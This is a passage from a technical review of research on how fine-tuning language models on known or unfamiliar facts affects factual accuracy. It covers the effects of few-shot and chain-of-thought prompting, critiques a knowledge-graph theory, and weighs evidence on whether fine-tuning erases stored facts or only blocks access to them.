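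The way the researchers sorted the questions may have added to the damage. They collected only five answers per MMLU question and counted the question as known if any answer was correct. A model choosing at random would pass that test 76% of the time (1 − 0.75⁵). The questions a model got wrong all five times are therefore often ones where it strongly favors a wrong option. Training on many of them might teach the model to avoid the option it would otherwise choose, which would hurt its performance on questions where that option is right. Nobody has tested this idea, and it doesn't explain why the damage was so much greater for Llama base than for the other models.

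Comparing the probabilities that each model assigns to the four letters would largely settle the matter, since it requires no written answer. More generally, the measured benefit of reasoning depends on how researchers obtain the direct answer. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) found that 29 open-weight models still answered at length a third of the time when told to show no working. Chain-of-thought prompting raised the score of the most accurate of the 36 models they tested by 2.7 points compared with asking for a direct answer, and by 16.0 points compared with forcing one.

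### Biographies

A biography contains many claims, and some can be true while others are false, so exact match is useless. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, proposed splitting a text into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information, and checking each one against a knowledge source such as Wikipedia. The score of a single text *y* is

$$f(y) = \frac{\text{number of supported atomic facts in } y}{\text{number of atomic facts in } y}$$

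and a model's FActScore is the average of *f* over the prompts it does not refuse. Take the sentence "Marie Curie was a chemist, born in Kraków, who won two Nobel Prizes." It contains three atomic facts, one of them false (she was born in Warsaw), so it scores 67%.

The metric measures precision, the share of claims that are true, and ignores what the text leaves out, so a model can raise its score by writing less. *OpenFActScore* (2025), which describes an open-source version, points out that the method also treats every fact as equally important and assumes that the source can settle each one beyond dispute.

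Gong and colleagues fine-tuned Llama base and Mistral base on entries from WikiBios, a set of biographies. They had each model write two short answers about every person in the training data, then called the higher-scoring entries known and the rest unfamiliar. Because these labels are relative, a known entry may well contain facts the model could not produce. They capped answers at 32 tokens, or roughly two dozen words, so each biography is only about a sentence long.

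Across the two models and two checkpoints, the gap was 1.9 to 2.9 points with direct prompting and 1.9 to 3.4 points with few-shot prompting, counting both of the paper's slightly different sets of few-shot scores. The gap barely changed, but it was so small to begin with that a test on 500 people could hardly have detected a change.

Training time mattered far more than the choice of facts. Between early stopping and convergence, all four models lost 9 to 11 points, and the models tuned on known facts lost nearly as much as those tuned on unknown facts.

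The biography experiment used only plain examples, without step-by-step prompting, so its results are not evidence that chain-of-thought prompting fails on long answers.

### Does reasoning help with long answers?

Research on models without this fine-tuning gives some idea of what to expect. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) compared two reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, with non-reasoning models from the same developers. It measured precision with VeriScore, a relative of FActScore that checks claims against web search results. Averaged over six sets of prompts, DeepSeek-R1 scored 44.7%, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, and QwQ-32B scored 38.3%, compared with 51.4% for Qwen-2.5-32B. On biographies, the reasoning models trailed by 8 and 11 points.

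These models differ in their training as well as in whether they reason, and Chen and colleagues suspect the training is responsible, because it rewarded correct answers in mathematics and programming and put little emphasis on facts. OpenAI's tests of its own models support this. With web browsing off, the reasoning model o3 got 24.2% of its claims wrong on the FActScore prompts, compared with 5.6% for GPT-4o, which doesn't reason first. The figure for the later reasoning model GPT-5-thinking was 3.7%, so reasoning before a long answer evidently doesn't have to make it less accurate.

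A cleaner comparison switches reasoning on and off in the same model. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) includes this test on SimpleQA, a set of hard questions with short answers. Reasoning raised accuracy in all four models, for example from 20.1% to 41.4% in GPT-5 and from 12.6% to 22.4% in Gemini 2.5 Flash. But Gemini's share of wrong answers also rose, from 29.1% to 48.1%, because it declined fewer questions. Extra guesses can't lower a score that counts only correct answers, but every extra false claim in a biography lowers precision. Answering more often could therefore make reasoning look helpful on short questions and harmful on long answers.

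Doubtful claims in the reasoning can also end up in the answer. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) used web evidence to label each reasoning step as reliable or unreliable, then had GPT-5 revise 1,000 answers to use only the reliable steps, which raised the average share of supported claims from 67.8% to 79.8%. They also trained models to label their own steps and write their answers accordingly. For Qwen3-8B on biographies, this raised a combined score for precision and coverage from 39.9 to 49.7.

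Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to attach a confidence estimate to each claim, and the share of correct claims in its biographies rose from 45.7% to 65.9%. Most of the gain, from 49.2% to 64.7%, came in a stage where the training examples contained the same claims but differed in the stated confidence and the reasoning behind it. The model probably didn't learn many new facts about people that way. It more likely got better at judging which claims to make.

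Chen and colleagues reported a similar improvement from training the same Llama model to reason about facts, with average precision rising from 45.0% to 68.1%. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, could not reproduce it in a rerun, where biography precision rose only from 35.8% to 36.9% and the number of supported claims fell. But they used a tenth of the original training, so their result is weak evidence about the full method.

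Their study's implications for measurement are more worrying. When they checked biography claims against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points for the methods that wrote long answers, and the ranking of the methods changed. Scores also vary between papers. For the same untrained Llama model, Chen and colleagues report biography precision of 25.9%, Amatya and colleagues report 35.1%, and Liu and Wang report 45.7%. A factuality gap of 2 or 3 points on biographies is therefore very hard to interpret, even within one paper that scores both models the same way.

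Reasoning can improve long answers when developers train a model to leave out low-confidence claims. None of these studies compared known-tuned with unknown-tuned models, so it remains unclear whether a step-by-step prompt alone would narrow the gap on biographies.

### Reworded questions and distant tests

Gong and colleagues also checked whether the gap depends on the exact wording of the questions. They had a GPT-4-class model rewrite the 2,000 EntityQuestions test questions with minor, moderate and radical changes, then tested the Llama base models on each version. Accuracy fell on all three versions, and the gap stayed large.

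The damage does not seem to be tied to the exact wording of the training questions, because paraphrasing them did not avoid it. The result also suggests that examples and reasoning steps do more than make the prompt look different from the training data. The fall in accuracy is harder to interpret, since a radical paraphrase can change a question's meaning or lead a model to reply in a full sentence, which exact-match scoring counts as wrong.

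Changing the subject of the questions had a much larger effect. The researchers took the models fine-tuned on EntityQuestions and gave them three further tests with direct prompting. To measure how far each test lay from the original one, they used a separate model that turns questions into vectors and compared the vectors by cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction. The gaps below are averages over the four models:

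| Test | Similarity to the original test | Gap, early stop | Gap, convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntityQuestions, kinds in the training data | – | 11.7 | 14.1 |
| EntityQuestions, other kinds | 0.86 | 5.5 | 8.0 |
| PopQA | 0.82 | 5.6 | 6.7 |
| MMLU | 0.55 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

On other questions about named entities, roughly half the gap remained. On MMLU, the gap disappeared without any special prompt, and no pair of models differed by more than 1.8 points. Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts about birthplaces and record labels therefore did no more harm to answers about law or physics than fine-tuning on familiar ones. For Llama base, training on unfamiliar MMLU questions did hurt performance on MMLU, so the damage seems limited to questions similar to those used in training.

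However, distance may not be why the gap disappears. MMLU differs from the other tests in format as well as subject, and a model that can't produce a name may still recognise it among four options. Turning the EntityQuestions test into multiple choice would separate the two explanations. The similarity scores can't separate them, because the tests that scored 0.86 and 0.82 are almost equally similar and showed similar gaps, which leaves MMLU as the only distant test.

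The table compares all these tasks. It shows the direct gaps in points at the early stop and at convergence, averaged where a row covers several models. The last two columns show the change from direct prompting.

| Task | Direct gap | Few-shot | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntityQuestions | 11.7 / 14.1 | Narrowed, but barely for Mistral Instruct at convergence | Narrowed |
| PopQA | 6.1 / 9.9 | Narrowed | Narrowed |
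| MMLU, Llama base | 2.6 / 3.2 | Widened | Widened |
| MMLU, Llama Instruct | 2.3 / 1.4 | Widened slightly | Narrowed slightly / unchanged |
| MMLU, Mistral base | 7.5 / 8.3 | Narrowed | Narrowed |
| MMLU, Mistral Instruct | 1.8 / 6.3 | Widened / narrowed | Widened slightly / narrowed |
| Biographies | 2.3 / 2.9 | Roughly unchanged | Not tested |
| Reworded EntityQuestions | Still large | Not reported | Not reported |
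| Other kinds of EntityQuestions, after EntityQuestions training | 5.5 / 8.0 | Not reported | Not reported |
| PopQA, after EntityQuestions training | 5.6 / 6.7 | Not reported | Not reported |
| MMLU, after EntityQuestions training | 0.0 / 0.0 | Not reported | Not reported |

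## The knowledge-graph argument for why prompts narrow the gap

Gong and colleagues explain their results with a knowledge graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by lines (edges) that stand for facts. In their theory, fine-tuning on known facts adds more edges to the graph than fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts, and a good prompt temporarily supplies the missing edges. The picture is helpful, but the proofs have serious gaps, and the most important step comes from an assumption.

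### Entities, answers and neighbours

Each node is an entity, such as a town or a country, and each kind of question has its own graph. For the question "Which country is this town in?", an edge runs from a town to its country if the model answers correctly. Other edges join neighbours, which are entities whose embeddings lie within a fixed distance of each other. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model.

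Imagine a small model in which the Tuscan towns Siena, Pisa and Lucca are neighbours and Punta Gorda has none. Asked directly, it gets all four towns wrong. It does name Italy for Siena after a few solved examples, so that fact is known, but no prompt makes it name Belize for Punta Gorda. One copy then learns the fact about Siena, and another learns the fact about Punta Gorda. Dotted lines join neighbours, and solid lines are right answers:

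```
Copy trained on Siena                 Copy trained on Punta Gorda

Siena ···· Pisa ···· Lucca            Siena ···· Pisa ···· Lucca
  |          |         |
  +------- Italy ------+                         Italy

Punta Gorda       Belize              Punta Gorda ------- Belize
```

The copy on the left was trained on one fact about Siena but now answers three questions correctly, because the training also improved its answers about neighbouring facts, while the copy on the right gained only the fact it was trained on.

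### How learning one fact adds several edges

This spreading is the content of Lemma 4.1: when a model memorises a fact, edges can appear between any neighbour of the subject and any neighbour of the answer. To prove it, Gong and colleagues follow a single training step in a simplified model. The step changes the weights so that the embedding of Siena pushes the output towards Italy. The same change also affects other towns, in proportion to how closely their embeddings align with Siena's, so Pisa gets almost the same push. (The published derivation has a sign error here, but correcting it doesn't change the conclusion.)

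The lemma's mechanism pushes similar subjects towards the same answer, or one close to it, which helps only if their correct answers are similar. It helps with Pisa, which is in Italy. But if the model learns that the capital of Tuscany is Florence, the mechanism also pushes the answer for neighbouring Umbria, whose capital is Perugia, towards Florence. In the associative-memory model of Kaplan and colleagues, this kind of spreading causes the damage. For example, learning that an invented town called Bergadena is in Greece pushes the answer for Milan towards Greece.

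Lemma 4.1 also only adds edges, but a model gives one immediate answer per question, so a new answer has to replace an old one that was sometimes right. A graph that can only grow cannot represent this loss of known facts, which was the most striking damage Gekhman and colleagues measured.

### From edges to the factuality gap

Theorem 4.1 links the graphs to test scores. If |*E*| is the number of edges in a graph, then

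$$\text{expected factuality gap} \;\propto\; |E_{\text{known-tuned}}| - |E_{\text{unknown-tuned}}|$$

In the example, the copies have three edges and one edge. On a test of all four towns, they score 75% and 25%.

Gong and colleagues formally define an edge as a link from a subject to whatever the model predicts, right or wrong. Every subject then has exactly one edge, so both graphs have the same number of edges and the theorem gives a gap of zero. The theorem works only if edges stand for right answers, as they do in the drawing. But then it is nearly true by definition, since a model with more right answers scores higher on a random sample of the questions.

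Gong and colleagues claim that training on known facts produces more right answers in the first place. They argue that few-shot examples work by giving the model a pattern to imitate. If such a prompt brings out a fact, the fact's subject and answer probably resemble those in many possible examples, so they have many neighbours in the knowledge graph. Learning that fact then adds several edges to the graph, while learning an unfamiliar fact usually adds just one.

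They infer these neighbourhoods from the prompting results rather than counting them. A model may also answer correctly because it has stored a fact well, even if the name resembles nothing else. In Gekhman and colleagues' work, the model gave the right answer for HighlyKnown facts under ten prompts with different examples. Good storage seems a simpler explanation for this than a resemblance to so many examples.

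### Why distance should shrink the gap

Theorem 4.2 covers tests that differ from the training data. If the test entities are no longer neighbours of the training entities, neither kind of training can add useful edges, and the gap should disappear. Let γ be the average cosine similarity between test and training entities, and τ the similarity above which two entities count as neighbours. Gong and colleagues bound the chance that a training fact helps with a test fact by

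$$\left(\frac{\gamma}{\tau}\right)^2$$

with one factor for the subject and one for the answer, which they treat as independent. The bound comes from Markov's inequality, which holds only for quantities that are never negative, and cosine similarity can be as low as −1. If half of all pairs had a similarity of 1 and half had −1, the average would be zero although half the pairs were neighbours. Real embeddings are rarely so extreme, so this is a hole in the proof more than a practical objection.

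The measurements fit the general idea but not the formula. The gap vanished on MMLU, where the similarity was 0.55, although the theorem requires a similarity of zero for that to happen. If the gap shrank with the square of the similarity, the gaps of 5.5 and 8.0 points on the other kinds of EntityQuestions (similarity 0.86) would imply gaps of about 2 and 3 points on MMLU. The formula is only an upper bound, so it allows a smaller gap without explaining it. The measured similarities also compare whole questions, using a separate embedding model, while the proof is about how the language model itself represents entities.

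### What a few-shot prompt adds

Theorem 5.1 is the argument about prompts. Gong and colleagues treat a prompt as a small graph of its own, which joins the model's graph while the model answers. Both models receive the same extra edges, but an edge adds nothing to a graph that already has it. Suppose the prompt supplies 10 right answers on a 100-question test:

| Situation | Known-tuned model | Unknown-tuned model | Gap |
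|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 40 | 28 | 12 |
| 8 of the 10 answers already in the known-tuned graph, 3 in the other | 40 + 10 − 8 = 42 | 28 + 10 − 3 = 35 | 7 |
| 3 of the 10 answers already in the known-tuned graph, 8 in the other | 40 + 10 − 3 = 47 | 28 + 10 − 8 = 30 | 17 |

The gap shrinks when the prompt overlaps more with the known-tuned graph than with the unknown-tuned graph, and grows when the reverse is true. Gong and colleagues assume that any prompt close enough in meaning to the test data overlaps more with the known-tuned graph. In this arithmetic, that assumption is equivalent to the conclusion, so the proof doesn't explain why the gap narrows.

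A larger graph would overlap more with a random set of edges, but this effect is much too weak to explain the results. With few-shot prompting, the gap for Llama base on EntityQuestions fell from 12.1 to 2.7 points at the early stop. If the prompt's edges fell evenly across all questions, the prompt would have to supply the right answer to 78% of them to narrow the gap this much, and the unknown-tuned model would score about 84%. It actually scored 39.1%. The prompt must therefore have helped mainly with questions that the known-tuned model already answered correctly. This would be expected if the prompt restored access to lost facts, but the graph theory does not explain it.

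The experiment with unfamiliar examples also tests the theory. These examples should widen the gap, because their facts should overlap more with the graph of the unknown-tuned model, which was trained on them. On EntityQuestions, however, the gap narrowed in seven of eight comparisons and stayed the same in the other. The average gap fell from 11.7 to 5.0 points at the early stop and from 14.1 to 12.5 at convergence. The narrowing runs against the prediction, though its smaller size at convergence, when the model had fitted those facts, fits the theory better.

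In this theory, no prompt can lower a score, because adding edges can't remove right answers. But plain examples lowered the score of the Mistral base model tuned on known facts by almost 5 points at the early stop.

### What a chain of thought adds

Gong and colleagues describe the chain in a chain-of-thought prompt as a path of facts from the subject to the correct answer, and they add this path to both graphs. Both models then answer every question that has such a path, so those questions contribute nothing to the gap, which would be zero if the chains covered the whole test.

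Perfect chains may not shrink the gap if they cover only part of the test. Suppose they cover 50 of 100 questions, of which the known-tuned model originally got 10 right and the unknown-tuned model got 20. On the other 50, the two models got 30 and 8 right, so their original scores were 40 and 28. The chains make all 50 covered answers correct, which raises the scores to 80 and 58 and widens the gap from 12 points to 22. To rule this out, the proof also needs the assumption that the known-tuned model originally did at least as well as the unknown-tuned model on the covered questions.

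A bigger problem is that the model isn't given a correct path. Each fine-tuned model writes its own chain, so the two chains can differ and either can be wrong. *Thinking to Recall* found that false intermediate facts make a false final answer more likely. Sometimes the chain begins with the fact that the model may have lost. In Dang and colleagues' exercises, for example, answering a question about the field of someone's degree starts with recalling the degree.

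One experiment by Gong and colleagues comes close to the ideal chain. They took questions that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct could answer and inserted stray symbols into the names until it failed. They then fine-tuned one copy on the normal questions and another on the altered ones, and tested each on the kind of question it was trained on. At the early stop, the copy trained on normal questions scored 83.1% and the other scored 44.7%. When told to remove the symbols and then think step by step, they scored 86.7% and 84.1%.

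Here a correct path exists because removing the symbols from the unfamiliar spelling restores a familiar name, and the fact was already in the model's weights. The two copies were also evaluated on different tests, so the original 38-point gap partly reflects how hard the altered names were to read.

### The limits of the theory

Theorem 5.1 predicts a smaller gap for every valid prompt, but plain examples widened the gap for Llama base on MMLU. Part of the widening may come from the measurement, because the direct scores were probably too low, as the previous section explained. Three examples may also be too few to be close in meaning to questions from 57 subjects, in which case the theorem doesn't apply. But without a way to measure that overlap in meaning in advance, any failed prediction could be explained by calling the prompt invalid.

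The simplified model also differs a lot from the models in the experiments. It has one attention layer with one head, represents each entity as a single token, and keeps the embeddings fixed during fine-tuning. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and most names take several tokens. The link between edges and scores also depends on every pair of nodes being equally likely to have an edge and on the test questions being a random sample.

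Gong and colleagues concede that they derived the framework from their observations and that it may lack full formal generality. They add that its assumptions may not hold for other domains, architectures or prompt formats, and that it doesn't fully explain the results on MMLU and biographies.

### Examples as a guide to the right fact

Two theories from 2026 give examples a different role, which is to indicate what the model should look up. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) uses the prompt "Albert Einstein → Germany, Isaac Newton → England, Marie Curie → ?". The examples show that the question is about nationality but don't contain the answer, so the model has to retrieve "Poland" from its weights.

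The model has one attention layer followed by a hand-built memory. The memory stores every fact as a subject, a relation and an answer, and returns the answer when given the subject and relation. The model works in two steps, which resemble a very short chain of thought. It first identifies the relation that fits the examples, then combines that relation with the new subject to look up the answer.

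It can be hard for a model to identify which relation a prompt demonstrates. Suppose Jack was born in Boston and works in New York, while Alice was born in New York and works in Boston. The prompt "Jack → Boston, Alice → New York" is about birthplaces, but a model that pays equal attention to all four names can't distinguish which person goes with which city, so birthplace and workplace both score 0.5. If the model gives weights of 0.4 to Jack and Boston and 0.1 to Alice and New York, birthplace scores (0.4 + 0.4)² + (0.1 + 0.1)² = 0.68, while workplace stays at 0.5. Huang and colleagues proved that fine-tuning produces such a solution from very few training prompts, and in their experiments eight were often enough.

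Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, studied how a model acquires this ability. They pre-trained a two-layer model on artificial descriptions of 256 subjects with eight attributes each. It could recall the facts in sentences like those it had seen, but scored almost zero when the prompt contained only pairs of subjects and attributes. After fine-tuning on such pairs for half of the subjects, it succeeded on the other half too. The fine-tuning data contained no facts with the other half as subjects, so it must have taught the model a new way to reach facts it already had.

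The theories differ on whether unfamiliar facts should work as examples. In the model of Huang and colleagues, an unfamiliar pair matches nothing in memory, so it can't reveal the relation. In a simplified version of their model, Vasudeva and colleagues infer the relation from the answers alone, so a list of countries would be enough even if the language model had never heard of the places paired with them. Gong and colleagues' results on EntityQuestions fall in between, because unfamiliar examples helped the unknown-tuned models, but less than known ones did.

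Neither theory explains the factuality gap by itself, because neither models fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts. The test questions also state the relation in words, as in "Who is Caitlin Thomas married to?", so the examples don't need to reveal it. Revealing the relation would help only if fine-tuning had made the model respond less well to the question's wording. The attention studies described earlier point to a different weakness, since they found that the model attends less to the person's name.

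### Facts that the weights don't contain

In the knowledge-graph argument, a prompt can supply any missing edge, and a chain of thought is assumed to contain the right answer. A fact therefore counts as answered once the prompt covers it, whether the model lost it or never stored it. The only realistic source for a fact the model never stored is a neighbour. A model that knows nothing about a Tuscan village might guess from its name that it is in Italy, but it can't work out whom somebody married from similar names.

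The lookup theories lead to the clearer prediction that prompts should recover stored facts but do little for absent ones beyond improving guesses. If a fact were missing from the memory Huang and colleagues built, the examples could still identify the relation, but nothing stored would favour the right answer. However, both teams gave their models every fact from the start.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They count a fact as encoded if a model can produce it, without reasoning, after reading the passage that leads up to it. In models trained to reason before answering, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts that the models couldn't recall directly, but at most 20% of the facts that failed the encoding test. Correct answers in that second group may be inferences, guesses or stored facts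 that the test missed.

This large difference fits the view that prompts help a model retrieve facts it already stores better than a theory in which prompts can add any edge to the knowledge graph. But the models tested were general-purpose ones that had not been fine-tuned on unfamiliar facts. The finding applies to the factuality gap only if that kind of fine-tuning leaves the lost facts in the weights.

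## Does fine-tuning erase facts or block access to them?

A different prompt may recover a fact that the model still stores but can't access. If fine-tuning has erased the fact, a different prompt can help only when the model can infer the answer from other things it knows. For example, a model that has lost the link between Milan and Italy might still know that Milan is in Lombardy and that Lombardy is in Italy. Most facts about spouses and record labels can't be inferred this way.

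Experiments have found that fine-tuning can erase facts and can also block access to them, sometimes in the same model. In several of these experiments, most of the missing facts could be recovered, but often only by changing the weights again, which a prompt can't do.

### How new facts interfere with old ones

Kaplan and colleagues looked for the cause of the 15-point fall they had measured in a small Qwen model. The training set contained 8,000 known facts and 8,000 unfamiliar ones, covering which countries places are in, capitals, and the languages and origins of artworks. Accuracy fell more on facts the model knew less securely. On MaybeKnown facts, which the model had got right under some prompts and wrong under others, it fell from about 64% to 43%.

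However, training only on reliably known facts cut accuracy on WeaklyKnown facts, which the model had produced only in occasional sampled answers, from about 16% to 4–5%. The mixed training set left it at about 14%. Interference from new facts can't explain the drop, because the first training set contained none. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that such training favours a way of recalling facts that works only for well-stored ones. A model tuned only on known facts may therefore also fail to access some facts it has stored, and the factuality gap would not reveal this.

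They considered three explanations for the main effect. The model might pick up a general habit of guessing, it might run out of room for facts, or new facts might disturb old ones with similar internal representations. To tell these apart, they taught the model invented places, each paired with a real country. Some had realistic names such as Bergadena, which joins parts of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers such as Loc_fcfb46ee.

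The model learned all the invented facts in every run. After it learned a million invented places with name-like names, its accuracy on real places was 39 points below its peak. When the invented places had random identifiers instead, accuracy fell by 0 to 4 points, however many the model learned. A lack of capacity would have caused similar losses in both cases. Replacing the real countries used as answers with invented names or random labels made almost no difference to the results.

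Kaplan and colleagues also made intermediate names by swapping one or two pieces of a name-like name for pieces of random identifiers. With 10,000 invented places of each kind, the loss followed the similarity between the invented names and real cities:

| Invented names | Cosine similarity to real cities before fine-tuning | Fall in accuracy on real places, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
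| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

This is good evidence that similarity matters. It is weaker evidence against a habit of guessing, because a model could learn to guess only when a name looks like a place name. That habit would also spread more easily to Milan from Bergadena than from Loc_fcfb46ee.

### The Milan example in numbers

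To explain why similarity should matter, Kaplan and colleagues treat the model's store of facts as an associative memory. Each subject *x* has a vector $k_x$, called its key, and each answer *y* has a vector $u_y$. The memory is a matrix *W* with one term for every stored fact, and the model gives the answer with the highest score:

$$W = \sum_{x} u_{\text{answer}(x)}\,k_x^{\top}, \qquad s_y(x) = u_y^{\top} W k_x$$

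One training step on "Bergadena is in Greece" adds a new term to *W*. The score of any answer *y* for Milan then changes by

$$\Delta s_y(\text{Milan}) = \eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_{\text{Greece}} - \bar u\rangle \times \langle k_{\text{Bergadena}},\, k_{\text{Milan}}\rangle$$

Here η is the learning rate and $\bar u$ is the average answer vector, weighted by the probability the model gave each answer before the step. The factor before the multiplication sign is how strongly the step favours answer *y*, and it is the same for every old town. The last factor is the overlap between the two keys, which determines how much of that effect applies to Milan.

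Suppose that Italy's score for Milan is 1 point above Greece's, and that the part before the multiplication sign is 0.5 larger for Greece than for Italy. With an overlap of 0.7, each such fact raises Greece's score by 0.35 points relative to Italy's, so after three facts the model places Milan in Greece. With an overlap of 0.02, each fact adds only 0.01 points, so the same change would take more than a hundred facts.

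Real training facts have many different answers, so their pushes partly cancel. The disturbance then grows with the square root of the number of new facts, and the chance of losing an old fact *h* is roughly

$$\Pr[\text{forget } h] \approx g\!\left(\frac{m_h}{\eta\sqrt{S_h/d}}\right), \qquad S_h = M \times \text{mean squared overlap with } h$$

where *g* is a decreasing function, $m_h$ is the lead of the correct answer before fine-tuning, *M* is the number of new facts and *d* is the length of the vectors. A hundred times as many new facts make the disturbance ten times as large. Facts with a small lead are the first to go, which fits the heavier losses among MaybeKnown facts.

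The formula can't be taken literally because it holds the keys fixed during training and assumes that every new fact has a different answer, which wasn't true of the countries in the experiment. Kaplan and colleagues use it only to predict which conditions do more harm, and even this fails if the measured similarities are used as the overlaps. A million random identifiers with an average similarity of 0.45 would give an *S* of at least 200,000, while *S* for 10,000 name-like places can't exceed 10,000. The identifiers should then do more damage, but they did less. Much of the 0.45 may be similarity that all names share inside the model, and its effects may largely cancel out.

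In this picture, the term that links Milan to Italy is still in *W* after Greece's score has overtaken Italy's. Another input might still recover the link, for instance by raising Italy's score through other associations. But if thousands of new facts have added enough noise, the old term may be unusable in practice even though nothing has deleted it. The distinction between storage loss and access failure is therefore not always sharp.

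### Preventing the loss

Kaplan and colleagues tested two ways of avoiding the damage. One is to train only some of the model's layers. Besides attention layers, a model has feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and seem to store many of its facts. The other is self-distillation, which trains the whole model but limits how far its predictions drift. They first trained the model on known facts for one epoch and kept a frozen copy. They then continued on the full training set, penalising the model whenever its next-token probabilities moved away from the copy's.

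The table gives percentages for the small Qwen model:

| Training method | Unfamiliar training facts learned | Held-out known facts correct |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, known facts only | – | 95.8 |
| All weights | 94.6 | 78.0 |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1 | 78.2 |
| Attention layers only | 1.0 | 93.1 |
| All weights with self-distillation | 93.4 | 90.8 |

Training only the attention layers works because the model hardly learns the new facts. It still learns how to answer the questions, scoring 94.6% on the known training facts. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only one part of the feed-forward layers, they got an intermediate result: the model learned 24% of the unfamiliar facts and kept 88% of the held-out ones. They write in an appendix that training the whole attention block doesn't help, but their figures contradict this. Freezing the attention layers gave no protection, so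 Dang and colleagues' method, which reduced errors by keeping attention close to its original behaviour, may depend on more than leaving those weights unchanged.

Self-distillation is more useful when the new facts matter. It kept accuracy about 2 points below its 93% peak, and the model learned almost as many new facts as before. Methods that limited how far the weights could move left accuracy much lower, at 80% to 83%. Preserving only the probabilities of the 76 likeliest tokens at each position was enough, whereas preserving those of 76 random tokens had no effect. The relative probabilities of plausible answers, such as Italy and Greece, therefore seem to need protection.

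Self-distillation and attention-only training also helped with ordinary instruction data, though the loss they prevented was smaller. After training on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of general requests and responses, accuracy on known facts was 7.4 points below its peak. Self-distillation reduced this drop to 1.7 points and attention-only training to 0.9. The test had only 229 questions, so the two methods differed by about two questions.

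These methods prevent the loss, so they don't show whether the facts remain in a model where it has already occurred. Kaplan and colleagues leave that question open, but note that some of the errors may reflect degraded recall, in which the new facts interfere with retrieving an old fact without erasing it.

### Ways to look for a missing fact

Researchers have used several tests to find out whether a fact is still there. A success means something different in each:

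| Test | What a success shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Let the model choose from a list of answers | The model can tell the right answer from the wrong ones offered | Whether it can produce the answer unaided |
| Ask with a different prompt | The model can reach the answer from some input | Whether it inferred or guessed the answer |
| Retrain on some old facts and test others | The tested facts were still in the weights | Whether any prompt could bring them out |
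| Edit the weights without using the old facts | The old facts were still in the weights | Whether any prompt could bring them out |

A failure is harder to interpret in every case, since the next test might succeed.

### Asking in another way

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Saying*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice medical questions, training it to give the correct option and an explanation. Exact-match accuracy on TriviaQA's open-ended questions fell from 65.0% to 44.0%, while accuracy on non-medical multiple-choice questions from MMLU stayed at about 65%. To rule out a difference in subject matter, they tested the same trivia facts with and without answer options. Accuracy fell from 63.1% to 43.8% without options but barely changed with them.

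They also examined 300 trivia questions that the original model had answered correctly and the fine-tuned model got wrong. In 77.3% of these cases, the answer had the wrong form or was too long. In one example, the model gave the right answer but then added an explanation. A simple prompt with four solved examples corrected 90% of the 300 answers.

The examples did more than correct the form of the answers. About 68 of the errors had other causes, such as a wrong name, a refusal or a correct answer that exact match didn't recognise. Only 30 questions remained wrong with the new prompt, so it must have corrected at least 38 of those 68. Some of this recovery may be due to chance, because a model's answers to questions it is unsure about vary from prompt to prompt, and Chen and colleagues had selected questions that the model had just got wrong.

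Their study is the most direct evidence here that a prompt can restore answers after fine-tuning. It applies only partly to the factuality gap, though, because they didn't sort the medical training data by which facts the model had already learned, and the explanations in that data trained the model to write long answers. Answer format is probably a smaller problem when the target answers are short, as the manual check by Gekhman and colleagues suggested.

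The wording of a prompt alone can make a stored fact seem absent. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, taught small language models the capitals of invented countries, always in sentences such as "The capital of X is Y." A 410-million-parameter model completed "The capital of X is" correctly for 99.5% of the facts they tested, but completed "- Capital of X:" correctly for 0.0%.

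A second copy was trained on other capitals in five forms, including questions and commands, before the same training on the new facts. It scored 97.7% on the list form, although neither stage of its training included that form. Both copies had learned the new capitals equally well, so the first must have lacked a way to retrieve them from the list form.

The words just before the answer mattered most. When Jang and colleagues changed the failing request to end in "is", the first copy's accuracy rose from 0.0% to 94.8%. Accuracy reached 96.3% when they kept the original request but replaced the model's internal state just before the answer with the state from a successful request. Adding an unrelated 30-token passage before the request had no such effect, so a longer prompt isn't enough on its own.

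The model had just learned these facts, and nobody had made it forget them, so the experiment doesn't measure how many old facts survive fine-tuning on unfamiliar ones. But it shows that a model can score zero on one kind of question even when it has stored the facts nearly perfectly.

### Recognising an answer

Choosing an answer from a list is easier than producing one, and further training affects the two abilities differently. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models 150 invented facts, such as the name of a drug that cures an invented disease, then trained the models on unrelated real facts. The models' ability to produce the invented answers collapsed, while their ability to judge whether a proposed answer was correct declined more slowly and levelled off higher.

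The collapse happened even though the models had instructions to reason before answering. This is a reason not to expect too much from a step-by-step prompt, although Davidson and colleagues didn't compare it with direct prompting. The invented facts also had few connections to anything else the models knew, so the models had little to reason from.

Another part of the study shows why recognition is weak evidence. Davidson and colleagues replaced the answers to some invented facts and trained the models on the new versions. The models gave the new answer when asked for it, but accepted both the old and new answers when asked to check them. Some trace of the old fact had evidently survived, but a model that accepts two conflicting answers can't be relied on to find the right one. Similarly, good scores in the trivia experiment when options were provided don't guarantee that the model could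 have produced the missing names.

### Recovery through the weights

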